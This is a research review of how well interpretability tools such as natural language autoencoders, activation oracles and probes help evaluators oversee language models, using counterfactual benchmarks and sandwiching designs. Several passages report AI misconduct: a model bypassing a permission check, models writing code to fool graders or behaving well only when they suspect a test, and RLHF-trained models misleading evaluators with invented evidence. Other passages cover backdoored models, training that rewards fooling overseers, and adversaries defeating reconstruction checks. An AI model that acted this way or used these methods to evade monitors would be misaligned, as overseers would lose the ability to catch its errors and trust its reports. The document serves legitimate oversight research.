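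A general shift towards "no effect" can look like uplift if the experiment has the wrong mix of true and false claims. If only one claim in five had been true, the same shift would have raised overall accuracy from about 74% to 77%, even though the evaluator had become no better at telling true claims from false ones. On the actual, nearly balanced data, accuracy fell by about 2 points. AUROC is the safer measure here because it does not depend on the mix.

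### Whether activations contain the causal link

Karvonen and colleagues offer several explanations for the missing link. It may not be in the activations, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or trace its computation. It may be in the activations but not appear in the tools' outputs. The evaluator may also need better ways of using the tools.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, lean towards the first explanation. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA's description of the activation at the final square and estimated whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers could check this estimate because they had also run the question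 without the misleading mark. The judge's score stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of NLA training. Changes that improved most other scores, such as feeding the NLA activations from many layers, did not improve this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation. Two models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, but a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could tell them apart, so the activations contained information about whether the hint had changed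 the answer. Language models that read the NLA's descriptions could recover little of this information, and the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Language models did no better with text from the logit lens or an activation oracle, although Denamganaï asked the oracle only to describe the text and never asked it about the hint.

This weakens the case that the information is absent, at least for hints. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of a single known cause, and an auditor investigating an unfamiliar behaviour would not know the cause or have labelled examples of it.

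NLA training may explain why the link would be lost. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough to identify an activation. A description can do that without covering what the activation does in the model. For `randomNum`, a phrase about generating a random integer between min and max could help rebuild the activation, but training would not reward adding that the names caused the error.

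Denamganaï's other experiment fits this argument. A judge that read NLA descriptions of ordinary WildChat conversations could usually tell which conversation they came from. It then had to distinguish a true account of the conversation from versions with one or two details changed. The baseline was the judge's score when given descriptions from an unrelated conversation. The right descriptions closed only 12% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score for one target model and about 25% for the other, while the transcript closed more than 90%. Many CHIVE edits also change a single detail, such as one word in a headline, so descriptions that capture only the gist are a poor guide to them.

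This explanation fits NLAs better than activation oracles, which developers train to answer questions. No similar count of causal statements exists for the oracle's answers, partly because those answers depend on what the evaluator asked.

### Reading without intervening

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the evaluators edit the prompt or change the target's activations, because every label is the result of a prompt edit. An evaluator who could edit the prompt could get the answer by running the same experiment. Steering could approximate that experiment, as could activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The study therefore does not test tools that intervene on the model, although such tools may be the more natural way to test a causal claim.

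The rule also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. If 0.81 is already close to the limit for a reader who cannot intervene, even an excellent tool would have shown almost no uplift. The MiniLM case suggests there was some room for improvement, since the NLA moved the evaluator from complete uncertainty towards the right answer, but a few such cases cannot establish how much. The comparison with the transcript-only arm is still fair, because the same limit applied to every arm.

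### Planted concepts and causes in the prompt

The same kinds of tool have given auditors clear uplift on models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what an auditor can look for in each case. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and the tools then tend to show concepts unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to guard a secret word, an auditor can often find the word simply by reading the activation at the point where the model's reply begins and looking for any concept that does not appear in the prompt.

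It would not have worked for `randomNum`. The names `max` and `min` were in the prompt, so a description that mentions them looks normal. The names were also only one of many things in the script that could have caused the error. For a natural behaviour like this one, the auditor has to work out which of many ordinary features caused it, and the outputs don't show that causal link.

A tool could still help by showing that the model gave one ordinary feature unusual weight. Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, makes this point in a comment on the project's forum post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. CHIVE had found a model that always chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows. The model wrote that it chose the show for its popularity, but when the investigator moved the title from the start of the list to the end, the model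 chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Marks thought a tool might have identified the show's position in the list as abnormally important. He calls the evaluation a fair test and the result a reason to think less of the tools.

He also says he never expected them to be most useful in this setting. CHIVE only includes behaviours that depend on something an investigator can edit in the prompt, so by design, methods that use only inputs and outputs can do well on it. He has more hope for cases where input-output methods struggle. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and it is very hard to write a realistic test in which a model could kill someone.

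Most CHIVE behaviours are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, Anthropic uses these tools on more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues accept that such behaviour may be easier to read from activations, and that any test with checkable answers is a proxy for the cases that matter. Many claims in system cards are also about what a model believed rather than what it would have done.

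One system card concluded that a model had viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. The CHIVE researchers point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it not viewed the bypass that way, which is a counterfactual claim. Most case studies of this kind also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on tool outputs should count only as suggestive evidence, which seems right, since plausible descriptions often misled the evaluators.

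### Suggesting causes and choosing between them

Defenders of these tools often say they are for suggesting explanations, which auditors then check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for this purpose. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply. That led the team to suspect, and later find, training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They doubt anyone would have thought to ask an activation oracle the right question.

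CHIVE gives the evaluator a proposed cause, so it does not test this use. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing it with the guessing test they ran on the rigged calculator, in which models saw only a description of the behaviour. The test covered all four case studies in the NLA paper that they counted as examples of this use. Both guessing models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, predate the paper. The table gives the number of attempts in which the published cause was among the first three guesses.

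| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian to an English prompt | Training data with translated prompts and untranslated replies | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a wrong calculator result | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model picks the rhyme before writing the line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
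| Repeats a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | The model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A tool adds little by suggesting a cause that a language model can guess from a one-paragraph description. But there are only four cases, and two of them are weak tests. The finding about couplets replicated earlier published work, which the guessing models may have seen in training. For the repeated wrong answer, the NLA team suspected memorisation before they used the tool. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes, and may have included details that pointed to them.

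The Russian reply is the strongest evidence for the tool. Opus 4.5 did worst on this case, naming the right cause first in only 3 of 10 attempts, and the cause lay in the training data, which no prompt edit can test. Even a correct guess would have left an auditor with several candidate causes and a large body of data to search. The descriptions gave the team a reason to search for one particular kind of faulty example.

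Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could usually produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, and that choosing among the guesses is harder. Choosing well matters more when checking is expensive. A CHIVE investigation tests a dozen or so prompt edits for about $2, so an auditor can afford many wrong guesses. Searching training data or retraining a model costs far more, and in those cases a tool that moved the right guess from fortieth place to second would be valuable even if it never produced a new idea. Nobody has measured this directly. An experiment could give auditors the same unexplained behaviours with and without an NLA, and count how many explanations each group checks before reaching the right one.

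## When success on a proxy task does not carry over

In an oversight experiment, predicting a model's output is a proxy task, one that is easier to do or easier to check than the judgement it stands in for. Some researchers treat prediction as the goal itself. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), for example, measures an explanation's usefulness by how accurately people learn to predict a classifier's output with its help, relative to a baseline. Two teams have directly tested whether people who predict a model better also make better decisions about it.

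### Predicting a verdict and making a decision

Buçinca and colleagues showed people 24 photographs of meals and the output of a simulated AI, which judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each meal's nutrients. They scripted the AI to be wrong on a quarter of the meals and wrote two types of explanation for it. An example-based explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. A rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and in one faulty case it listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

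In the prediction task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's verdict. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations got one type for half the meals and the other type for the rest.

| Measure | Example-based | Rule-based |
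|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions of the AI, faulty explanations | 40% | 41% |
| Preferred by, after the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by, after the decision task | 37% | 63% |

On the prediction task, the two types of explanation looked equally good, and most people preferred the examples. On the decision task, people rejected the AI's wrong answers more often when they had examples, yet most preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. Prediction accuracy would therefore have given no reason to choose one type over the other, and going by users' preferences in the decision task would have meant choosing the ingredient lists, which left more errors uncorrected.

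The mismatch between the tasks is narrower than the paper's title, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, might suggest. Overall accuracy did not differ between the explanation types on either task. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, so a 15-point advantage over the ingredient lists on those meals adds less than 4 points to overall accuracy, and the ingredient lists' slight edge on the other meals cancelled over half of that. The tasks gave different results for preferences and for what happens when the advice is wrong. The second difference matters more for oversight, since catching a model's errors is much of an overseer's job. It also rests on little data, because each person saw only about three wrong answers with each explanation type. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

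The prediction task also had no arm without explanations, so it could not measure uplift. Participants could see the true fat content, and the AI was right on 75% of the meals. A participant who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would give the correct verdict would have scored 75%, well above the 64% that participants achieved.

The decision task did have the necessary arms. People got 46% right without the AI, 68% with its answers, and 74% with answers and explanations. They would have got 75% right by copying the AI every time. The 6-point gain from explanations is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 implies, because the test treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent.

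### Forced and optional attention

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ in how much attention they demand. In the prediction task, participants had to read the explanation to predict the AI's verdict from it. In the decision task, people could look at the meal, glance at the AI's answer and move on. Participants in the prediction task had rated the ingredient lists as the more demanding type of explanation, so people in the decision task may not have read them and may have just accepted the AI's answer. They may also have trusted the lists more because the lists seemed to reflect more thought.

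A small follow-up study offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example-based explanations and ten found them easier to understand. These results resemble those of the prediction task rather than those of the online decision task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use a system, changed how these participants used it.

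The think-aloud study does not fully fit this account. Many participants said examples made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when they had examples, the opposite of the online result. The study had 11 participants, from a different background than the online participants, so either difference could come from who took part. The researchers also did not measure attention or effort in the online decision task. Photographs may make some errors easier to see, however carefully people look. A direct test would keep the decision task and vary only whether people must engage with the explanation, for instance by answering a question about it before they decide.

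When the evaluator is an AI, a proxy task that puts the tool's output directly in the prompt may overstate the tool's benefit to an agent that has to choose when to call it. A language model will process all of an explanation in its prompt, but an agent may not call the tool at all. This is one source of the tool-to-agent gap that Sheshadri and colleagues describe.

### Understanding a model without catching its errors

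Buçinca and colleagues used different people for the two tasks, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had the same people do both. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its formula. Every version made the same predictions except on one apartment, so any other difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

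For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. As expected, participants who saw a two-feature model with a visible formula guessed its predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than participants who saw an eight-feature model with a hidden formula.

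The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see it. This result averages over both formulas, but only the two-feature formula had made the model easier to predict. People who saw the eight-feature formula predicted the model worst of all.

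The later experiments help explain why. The result held when the researchers scaled prices down to typical American levels. It disappeared in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment themselves before learning about the model. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and nobody had to guess its prediction. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less, but the difference was no longer significant when a notice pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

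Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. They also suspected that guessing the model's prediction had pulled people's own estimates towards it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect returned in the fourth experiment, where people made no such guesses.

The experiments show that presenting a model in a way that makes it easier to predict can also make its errors harder to correct. Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best in the first experiment, but those who saw it in the fourth were worse at correcting the model's errors. The experiments covered one simple model and lay participants, so they do not show that access to a model's workings generally harms oversight. Simple changes to the interface, such as asking for the overseer's own judgement first or flagging unusual cases,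 might let people use the tool's information without overlooking details of the case.

### From planted hints to general questions

A proxy can also mislead when evaluators do the same kind of task on narrower material. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) studied a training method rather than an interpretability tool. They trained models to write reasoning that helps a second model, the monitor, predict the trained model's answer to a changed question.

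In one setting, the researchers planted a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the monitor predicted the answer the model would give without the hint. In the other, a language model wrote closely related questions, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training raised the monitor's score by about 35 points with planted hints and by about 2 points on the related questions.

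Some of this drop comes from the choice of measure. For general questions, Hase and Potts report plain accuracy. For hints, they report the G-mean, which combines the share of influential hints that the monitor catches (TPR) with its rate of false alarms (FPR):

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}.$$

Suppose hints change the model's answer in 20% of cases and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If training increases the share of these cases that the monitor catches from 25% to 81%, the G-mean rises by 40 points, from 50% to 90%, but accuracy rises by only 11 points, from 85% to 96%. The gap between 11 and 2 would still be large, but much smaller than the gap between 40 and 2.

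The researchers also trained separate models for the two settings, so the contrast does not come from a single model failing on a harder test. They found no transfer from one setting to the other. On two of the four datasets, a monitor that saw only the model's answers improved as well, so the improvement on general questions did not come from the written reasoning.

Results for different types of hint can be compared on the same measure. For hints in favour of an answer, training raised the G-mean of one large model from 34% to 72%. For hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. A small change in the type of hint removed most of the gain, so a result from one type should not be generalised to all planted hints, let alone to the causes of ordinary behaviour.

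Success on a more varied proxy task may carry over better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, using varied natural cases from their CHIVE pipeline. The models became much better at judging whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although the training had not targeted hints. This result concerns training, but it suggests that a broad proxy may be a safer guide to a narrow task than a narrow proxy is to a broad task.

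### Why researchers still need proxies

Karvonen and colleagues argue that evaluations of tools for explaining model behaviour still largely have to rely on proxies. Researchers can score a tool if they have another way to find out why a model behaved as it did, but an auditor who had that other way would not need the tool. The best available option is then a task with known answers whose questions have the same form as the real ones. In their case, the questions are about what caused an odd behaviour.

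On this view, better performance on the proxy is some reason to trust a tool where nobody can check it, and failure is a bad sign for the harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues say this requires the causes that researchers can test by editing a prompt to overlap with the causes that auditors use the tools to find. They are fairly optimistic about this overlap because many of their edits work by changing how the model interprets its input, which is the sort of thing activations should represent. Their finding of no uplift applies to real audits only to the extent that the two sets of causes overlap.

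The argument is convincing for questions that nobody can check, but it does not justify testing predictions instead of decisions when researchers can score the decisions. Buçinca and colleagues knew the fat content of every meal, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments their model would get wrong, so both teams could score decisions about as easily as predictions. Researchers can likewise plant a behaviour in a model and ask evaluators to find it, or ask them to judge answers that experts have already checked.

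Cost is another reason to use proxies, since a study with people can usually compare only a few tools. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed screening explanations by computer first. Their simulations, called SimEvals, work in three steps:

1. The researchers assemble the information that each participant would see, such as a data point and its explanation, and pair it with the correct answer to the participant's question.
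2. They train a small machine-learning model, the agent, to give the correct answer from that information.
3. They test the agent on new cases. Its accuracy indicates how much useful information the explanation contains for that task.

They compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, with human results from Hase and Bansal's study. The second was to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. The third was to detect whether a model's training data contained a particular error, the replacement of missing values with an average. The agents' figures below are for the largest amount of data tested.

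| Task | Information given | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | No explanation | 67% | 41% |

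When explanations produced large differences in the agents' performance, they also produced large differences in people's. Both agents and people did far better with LIME on the second task, and with SHAP and GAM on the third. Small differences did not reliably carry over. On the second task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The best method for one task did poorly on another, so a general ranking of explanations would have been little use.

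Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend SimEvals to help researchers choose what to test on people. The results support that use, but they do not address the problem that Buçinca and colleagues found. Two of the three tasks are predictions of a model's output, and a trained agent uses whatever information it receives, whereas a person may get tired, skip an ingredient list or defer to a confident answer. An explanation that fails the SimEvals screen probably lacks useful information, but one that passes may still not help a human evaluator.

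### How to validate a proxy

SimEvals also suggest a way to check a proxy, which is to run several tools on both the proxy and the task it stands for and see whether they rank in the same order. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and each method's performance in the cells. A proxy could be an extra row in that table.

1. Choose a target task in which evaluators make the oversight decision and researchers know the right answer.
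2. Choose several tools that are likely to differ in quality, including one that should be useless.
3. Measure each tool's uplift on both tasks, with the same kind of evaluator and a no-tool arm each time.
4. Rank the tools on each task and compare the rankings.

Spearman's rank correlation is a standard way to compare them. If $d_i$ is the difference between tool $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of tools, then, with no ties,

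$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, published data that allow a worked example. They asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier had labelled a picture correctly, which is a simple form of oversight. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and most also saw an explanation, either a heatmap of important pixels or the three most similar training images. One heatmap was a control that highlighted the main object without using the classifier. They ran the study once with varied, mostly everyday images and once with dog breeds, which are harder for lay people.

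| Explanation | Uplift on varied images, in points | Uplift on dog breeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar images | +3.6 | −4.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | +1.4 | −5.0 |
| GradCAM heatmap | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| Control heatmap | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The varied-image task would have been a poor proxy for the dog-breed task. The four tools rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the first task and 3, 4, 2, 1 on the second. The squared differences sum to 18, so $\rho$ is −0.8. With only four tools, a value this low or lower would occur by chance one time in six, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. But the similar images did significantly better than the control heatmap on varied images and significantly worse on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also scored heatmaps automatically, by how well the highlighted area matched a box people had drawn around the object, and these scores correlated poorly with people's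 accuracy.

A useful check needs more than four tools, because with four, only a perfect match between the rankings would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. With six, a rank correlation of about 0.83 meets that threshold. Researchers should also look at the size of the differences. On the second SimEvals task, agents' and people's rankings of the four conditions had a correlation of only 0.2, but both put LIME first by a wide margin and disagreed only about conditions that hardly differed.

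Developers of SAEs have the same problem because they usually compare designs by proxy scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) tested more than 200 SAEs and found that gains on the usual scores did not reliably improve practical performance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) then audited the benchmark's scores, and three of its checks would work equally well for oversight proxies.

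One precaution is to measure noise before ranking tools. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to reflect a real difference. For one measure, the threshold was 0.083 when the average score was only 0.094, so ranking tools by a single run would mostly reflect chance.

It also helps to test similar tools as well as very different ones. When Chanin compared SAEs with large differences in design, the rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44, but for variants of a single design it was only 0.08. A proxy that distinguishes a good tool from a useless one may still fail to show which of two versions of the good tool is better, and developers face that choice most often.

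The third is to include a tool known to be excellent. Chanin built artificial activations from known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect SAE. One standard measure scored it below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. In an oversight experiment, researchers could give some evaluators a correct, plain statement of what causes a behaviour, presented as if it came from a tool. If those evaluators do no better on the proxy task than the others, the proxy cannot detect a good tool.

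The two explanation types in Buçinca and colleagues' study tied on overall accuracy in both tasks, so comparing overall scores would have missed the difference between them. This suggests that researchers should also rank tools separately on the cases where the target model is wrong, and include enough of those cases to do so.

A proxy that passes all these checks has been shown to match only a target task with known answers. Nobody can run the same comparison on the uncheckable questions that Karvonen and colleagues have in mind. The comparison can still rule proxies out. If a proxy ranks tools wrongly for decisions researchers can score, it is a poor basis for trusting a tool on decisions they cannot score.

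## Sandwiching experiments with and without the tool

Oversight matters most where nobody can check the model's answers, but an experiment there cannot score its evaluators. Sandwiching avoids this problem by giving evaluators a task that they can't do well themselves but other people can. The evaluators are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a more capable model, but people who can do the task can still score their work.

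### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed it into a protocol with three parties:

- **Non-experts** understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some knowledge or skill that it requires.
- **The model** has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it.
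- **Experts** can do the task. They take part only at the end, to score the result.

The model's ability lies between that of the two groups of people, hence the name. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with debunked studies and bad advice from social media. People without medical training try to get only the good advice out of it, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Clinicians then check how well they did.

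The ban on expert help is essential, because people overseeing a model that outperformed every expert would have no such help. In an interpretability experiment, the ban also has to cover expert help that comes through the tool, such as a probe trained on clinicians' answers to the test questions.

The model must also be capable of the task, which for Bowman and colleagues means that a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, would make it perform well. This matters for white-box tools because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may have nothing in its activations that would correct a wrong answer.

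### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version. Participants could talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but could not inspect its internals or retrain it. The experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, although reading a story takes 15 to 30.

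Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU), because that person was not weaker than the model.

| Condition | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
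| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. On MMLU, they often asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

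Participants also became overconfident on MMLU. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The group vote was right on only 81% of the 84 questions where its confidence reached the maximum of 99%. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. Overseers who are certain of a wrong answer have no reason to look further, so a sandwiching experiment should record confidence as well as accuracy.

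Participants saw the correct answer after every question. This seems to have taught them little, as accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. With an unfamiliar interpretability tool, the same feedback could teach evaluators when to trust it, but real overseers could not learn this way. Bowman and colleagues planned to limit feedback to practice on a different task. Excluding strong participants after the experiment makes it harder to see cases where help is useless, so a screening test beforehand would be better.

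### Adding an interpretability tool

Researchers still use the protocol. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, compares how well a model meets users' intentions under non-expert and expert supervision. Bowman and colleagues suggested that interpretability might reveal knowledge that a model leaves out of its answers. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to have given weak evaluators an interpretability tool and scored them against experts.

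Such a study could build on the medical example. Lay evaluators read a patient's case and choose between two treatments, one of which the model recommends. The study would use five arms to separate the possible sources of a gain.

| Arm | What the evaluator has |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The case description |
| Model only | The case, the model's recommendation and a chance to question it |
| Tool | Everything in the model-only arm, plus the interpretability tool |
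| Sham tool | Everything in the model-only arm, plus realistic tool output that carries no information about the case |
| Expert | The case, judged by a clinician |

The model-only score minus the unaided score measures how much the model itself helps. This difference can be negative if the model is persuasive and often wrong. The tool score minus the model-only score is the oversight uplift. Comparing the tool with the sham tool tests whether the uplift depends on the content of the tool's output, since any extra material might make evaluators slow down and think. The expert score minus the model-only score is the room for improvement.

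The experts who set the correct answers should not be the ones who provide the expert score. A panel with plenty of time settles the correct answer for each case. Other clinicians then judge the cases individually, and the expert score is how often they agree with the panel. If the same people did both, they would score 100% by definition.

A sixth arm is useful when the tool is itself a language model, such as an activation oracle, because its own medical knowledge might help evaluators. Evaluators in this arm could get a strong model's comments on the transcript instead of the tool. If they did as well as evaluators with the tool, the tool's uplift would not be evidence that access to activations was necessary. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) similarly compared an observer that shares the target model's weights with a more capable model that read only the transcript,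 and with larger models trained on the same data as the observer but without the target's weights.

### The share of the gap recovered

The normalised gain from the prediction experiments compared an uplift with the distance to a perfect score. In a sandwiching experiment, the expert score can take the place of the perfect one, which gives the share of the gap recovered:

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{tool}} - A_{\text{no tool}}}{A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{no tool}}}.$$

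If evaluators choose the right treatment in 55% of cases without the tool and 65% with it, and clinicians do so in 85%, then $G$ is 10/30, or one third. $G$ is 0 if the tool did not help, 1 if it brought evaluators up to expert level, and negative if it made them less accurate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a similar measure, performance gap recovered, for strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels.

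The result depends on the choice of baseline. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants with the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, but only 40% of the gap between the best model-only score and experts. On QuALITY, the figures were 63% and 37%. The lower figures are more relevant to oversight, because people could have matched the model's score by copying its answers. For an interpretability tool, the baseline should be the model-only arm. Otherwise, $G$ will include gains that came from the model rather than the tool.

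The 55% above also depends on the expert score. The 90% for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of experts would do. If the true figure were 85%, the 55% would become 65%.

When the gap between the reference scores is small, $G$ can become meaningless. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, calculated the same ratio for probes on many datasets. On one about capital cities, the reference scores were 0.89 and 0.93, and the probes' ratios ranged from −0.93 to −8.43. Researchers should therefore always report the uplift alongside $G$.

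### Probes under sandwiching rules

Mallen and colleagues also come closest to running a sandwiching experiment with an interpretability tool. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In an addition task, for instance, the models accepted a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. Probes trained with correct labels could still recover the right answer from the activations almost as well in Bob's prompts as in Alice's.

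Real overseers would not have correct labels for hard questions. The researchers therefore trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful reference scores, which averaged 0.53 and 0.87. When the test was not restricted to harder questions, the best method recovered 89%.

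These results show that a tool built without expert labels can extract correct answers from a model that gives wrong ones. They do not measure uplift, because the researchers scored the probes directly and no evaluator used them. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, provided it makes different mistakes. Only an experiment with evaluators can show whether they manage to combine the probe's answers with those other sources.

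### Models that mislead the evaluator

The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment was often wrong, but nobody had trained it to persuade those particular evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much harder oversight is when training rewards approval. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people are likely to rate highly. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer about a QuALITY story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

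The training barely improved correctness, but it made errors much harder to catch. The share of wrong QuALITY answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. These shares rose even though evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and its faulty programs could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote. A tool tested only on the original model's more obvious errors could therefore look more effective than it would on the trained model's errors.

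Wen and colleagues also tried a white-box method, a probe, on the RLHF model, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had detected faulty programs with an AUROC of 99.3% in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. Perhaps the RLHF model had no internal sign that its answers were wrong, in which case no tool that reads activations would have found one.

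Adversarial sandwiching makes the pressure to mislead explicit. Let $w$ be the weak evaluator's score for an answer and $e$ the expert's score. One possible reward for the model is

$$r = w + \lambda(w - e).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the model is rewarded only for the weak evaluator's approval. Suppose approval is worth 1 and rejection 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a right answer that both the weak evaluator and the expert accept earns 1, and a wrong answer that only the weak evaluator accepts earns 1.5. The expert's scores affect the model's training, but the evaluators never see them, so the ban on expert help still holds. If evaluators with the tool keep judging well as $\lambda$ rises, that is much stronger evidence that the tool improves oversight than success against a model that makes honest mistakes.

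Researchers would need to train a separate model against each arm, because training a model to fool people without the tool does not push it to learn to fool the tool. Such attacks are a realistic concern. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that when explanations of activations are scored by reconstruction, as in NLA training, an adversary can exploit the check outright. The paper's alternative is to train the target model so that an independent probe can read chosen content from its activations. This check withstood an attacker who edited the explanation, but the experiments used small models, and the probe shows only what an activation stores, which the model may not use.

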